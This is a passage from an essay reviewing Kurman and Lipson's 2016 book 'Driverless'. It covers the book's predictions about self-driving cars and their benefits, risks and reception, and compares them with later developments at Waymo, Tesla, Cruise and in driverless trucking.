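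Route Fifty's *Saving lives by letting cars talk to each other* (2016) used the same Tesla crash to argue the opposite. It argued that if the car and the lorry had been exchanging their positions by radio, it wouldn't have mattered that the lorry was hard to see. Radio can warn of things that no camera can see, but only if they carry radios too, which pedestrians and fallen branches don't. At the end of 2016 the US government proposed requiring the radios in new cars, but it never adopted the rule, so driverless cars had to operate without them.

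### Benefits and harms

Kurman and Lipson's main argument for driverless cars was that they would save lives. Lipson said that 28,000 people a week died on the world's roads, and that each week of delay meant another 28,000 deaths. The World Health Organization estimated about 1.25 million deaths a year at the time, or 24,000 a week, so his figure was somewhat high. Delay would also cause fewer deaths than he implied, because even a perfect driverless car would take decades to replace existing cars.

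They also expected driverless cars to let old and blind people travel alone. Shared cars would need less parking, so cities could turn parking lots into parks and housing. In their article, they predicted the end of rush-hour traffic jams.

Lipson was more careful about this in his interview, saying that he and Kurman had "naively thought" driverless cars would be good for the environment but had become less sure during their research. Easier travel means people will travel more miles, though smoother driving and lighter cars would offset some of the damage. It is also unclear whether the cars would reduce traffic jams, since people who can work or sleep in a car may put up with longer journeys.

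Lipson expected driverless cars to affect more than truck and taxi drivers' jobs. Fewer crashes would mean less work for body shops and hospitals, and cities would lose income from parking tickets. He also expected new businesses to create jobs, but didn't estimate how many.

The joint article also describes more sinister risks. Hackers could steer a car off the road or take its passengers somewhere against their will. Taxis with facial recognition could collect data about customers that is then sold to advertisers. Kurman and Lipson's most original worry was "physical censorship", in which an authoritarian government uses its control of the software, without needing guards, to limit a person to approved destinations or stop people on a watchlist from travelling together.

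Kurman and Lipson thought that people, organisations and politics would be harder to deal with than the remaining technical problems, and they wanted a safety testing framework like the one for aircraft. The notes to their joint podcast interview, *Self-driving cars are just around the corner. Are you ready?*, list insurance as another problem, because existing policies are written for cars with human drivers. The notes also include a complaint that city planners were concentrating on public transport and neglecting driverless cars.

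The book's claims were less certain than those in its publicity. Kurman and Lipson described a future car with no steering wheel, side mirrors or tail lights, but some pages earlier they had warned that there was "no guarantee that such a vehicle will actually appear". In the last chapter they acknowledged that people might one day dismiss driverless cars as "just another over-hyped emerging technology".

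### Reviews, and Kurman's work since 2016

Reviewers liked the explanations best. Savirimuthu found the book well researched and clear, and the chapter on deep learning was one of his favourites. Inside Higher Ed praised the book for placing driverless cars in a much longer history of robotics and artificial intelligence.

They were less satisfied with the book's treatment of social questions. Inside Higher Ed's reviewer wanted more about employment, since about three million Americans drove trucks and delivery vehicles for a living and few other jobs paid a middle-class wage without a degree. Savirimuthu called the book US-centric and thought "the jury is out" on whether people would accept the loss of privacy. The book looks at transport mainly from a robotics perspective and draws little on sociology or transport planning. Its order is also unhelpful, because Kurman and Lipson reject smart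 highways before explaining what a car's own sensors can do.

Kurman has kept a fairly low public profile since then. Her page at Singularity University, which runs courses for business leaders, lists her as an expert on artificial intelligence, advanced manufacturing and economies, and says she once worked in Microsoft's Windows Server division. Her one listed session is "Making Sense of the Smart City". The page gives only the title, so it is unclear whether the session draws on the chapter she co-wrote against smart highways. The page puts the combined sales of "Fabricated" and "Driverless" at over 300,000 copies. Financial Sense says "Fabricated" alone sold more than 250,000, so "Driverless" probably sold far fewer.

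### What has happened since?

Lipson predicted in 2016 that the change to driverless cars would begin in about ten years, in a few places, and then spread gradually. That was a good forecast, though the change began slightly earlier than he expected. Waymo opened a taxi service without drivers to the public near Phoenix in 2020. By September 2026, after adding Denver, San Diego and Tampa, it operated in 14 US cities (Compton, 2026, *Waymo expands driverless robotaxi service to 3 major US cities*; Holt, 2026, *Waymo robotaxi rides are now open to the public*). The next month it added nearly 250 square miles in five areas (Lambert, 2026, *Waymo adds nearly 250 square miles of robotaxi coverage in 5 cities*). Lipson's other date, 2065 for the last human-driven car, is too far off to judge.

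The safety record is also encouraging. In a study published in 2025, Waymo's researchers compared its crashes per mile over 56.7 million driverless miles in Phoenix, San Francisco, Los Angeles and Austin with those of human drivers in the same areas. They used police records and adjusted for unreported crashes. Waymo's cars had 85% fewer crashes with a serious injury or worse, and 92% fewer that injured a pedestrian.

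An earlier Waymo study, covering about seven million miles, provides a rough check of Lipson's standard. Waymo's cars had 2.1 police-reported crashes per million miles, or about one every 476,000 miles, while human drivers had roughly one every 214,000. If "collision" means a police-reported crash, Waymo has met his standard.

These are Waymo's studies of its own cars, though they rely on crash reports it has to file with the government. They cover mostly warm cities with little snow. They also can't show whether the cars cause fewer deaths than human drivers, because average US drivers would cause fewer than one death in 56.7 million miles. A low average crash rate can also hide a specific fault. In late 2025, Austin's school district reported about 20 cases of Waymo cars illegally passing stopped school buses, and Waymo had to recall its software.

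Waymo's cars operate with an empty driver's seat, but they are less self-sufficient than the ones in "Driverless". The company maps an area in detail before it offers rides there, which fits Kurman and Lipson's description of stored maps but slows expansion. When a situation is unclear, the car can request advice from a remote worker. In December 2025, a power cut in San Francisco put out traffic lights across the city. The cars could treat a dark light as a four-way stop, but they sent so many requests for confirmation that a backlog built up, and many cars blocked the streets.

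Kurman and Lipson were less accurate about what would cause delay. Arizona and several other states welcomed the cars early, and technical problems and cost caused most of the delay. Uber sold its self-driving division in 2020. Ford and Volkswagen closed their joint venture, Argo AI, in 2022, and Ford returned to driver assistance. Regulators had good reason to suspend Cruise, General Motors' robotaxi company, after one of its cars dragged a pedestrian along a San Francisco street in 2023. General Motors stopped funding the robotaxis in 2024.

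Their warning about supervised systems has held up well. In 2024, federal regulators linked Tesla's Autopilot to at least 13 fatal crashes in which foreseeable driver misuse played a part. The same year, the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety found little evidence that partial automation prevents crashes. In October 2025, regulators began investigating Tesla's more capable system, Full Self-Driving, after reports that cars using it had run red lights and driven on the wrong side of the road.

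Deaths have continued. Landymore (2026) reports in *Tesla Driver Killed After Self-Driving Mode Stops* that a driver died when another vehicle hit their Tesla from behind after it stopped in the middle of a highway with one of the two systems running. In *Man Dies After Being Mowed Down by Self-Driving Tesla, Police Say*, Landymore (2026) reports that another Tesla killed a man crossing a highway at night and that police said it was in Full Self-Driving mode. Two cases can't show whether the systems are more dangerous than ordinary driving, and a fair comparison is difficult because people mostly use the systems on easier roads.

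Tesla is also the best counterexample to the claim that driver assistance can't grow into full autonomy. In 2025 it began a small robotaxi service in Austin, using software it had developed for its customers' cars, with an employee on board to monitor each ride. By September 2026 its Cybercab, designed without a steering wheel or pedals, was carrying passengers. The service still needed work. Landymore (2026) reports in *Cybercabs Are Taking Psychotic Routes* that one passenger's trip, which should have taken ten minutes, took an hour. The gradual route to full autonomy may work, but Waymo, which aimed for it from the start, achieved it years earlier.

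The large job losses have not happened yet. Lipson thought the change might start with trucks, and Inside Higher Ed expected trucks to be among the first vehicles to go driverless, but taxis came first. Driverless trucks now run on a few US highways, but Roberts (2026) judges in *Driverless 18‑wheelers are on a few highways* that widespread use is still a long way off.
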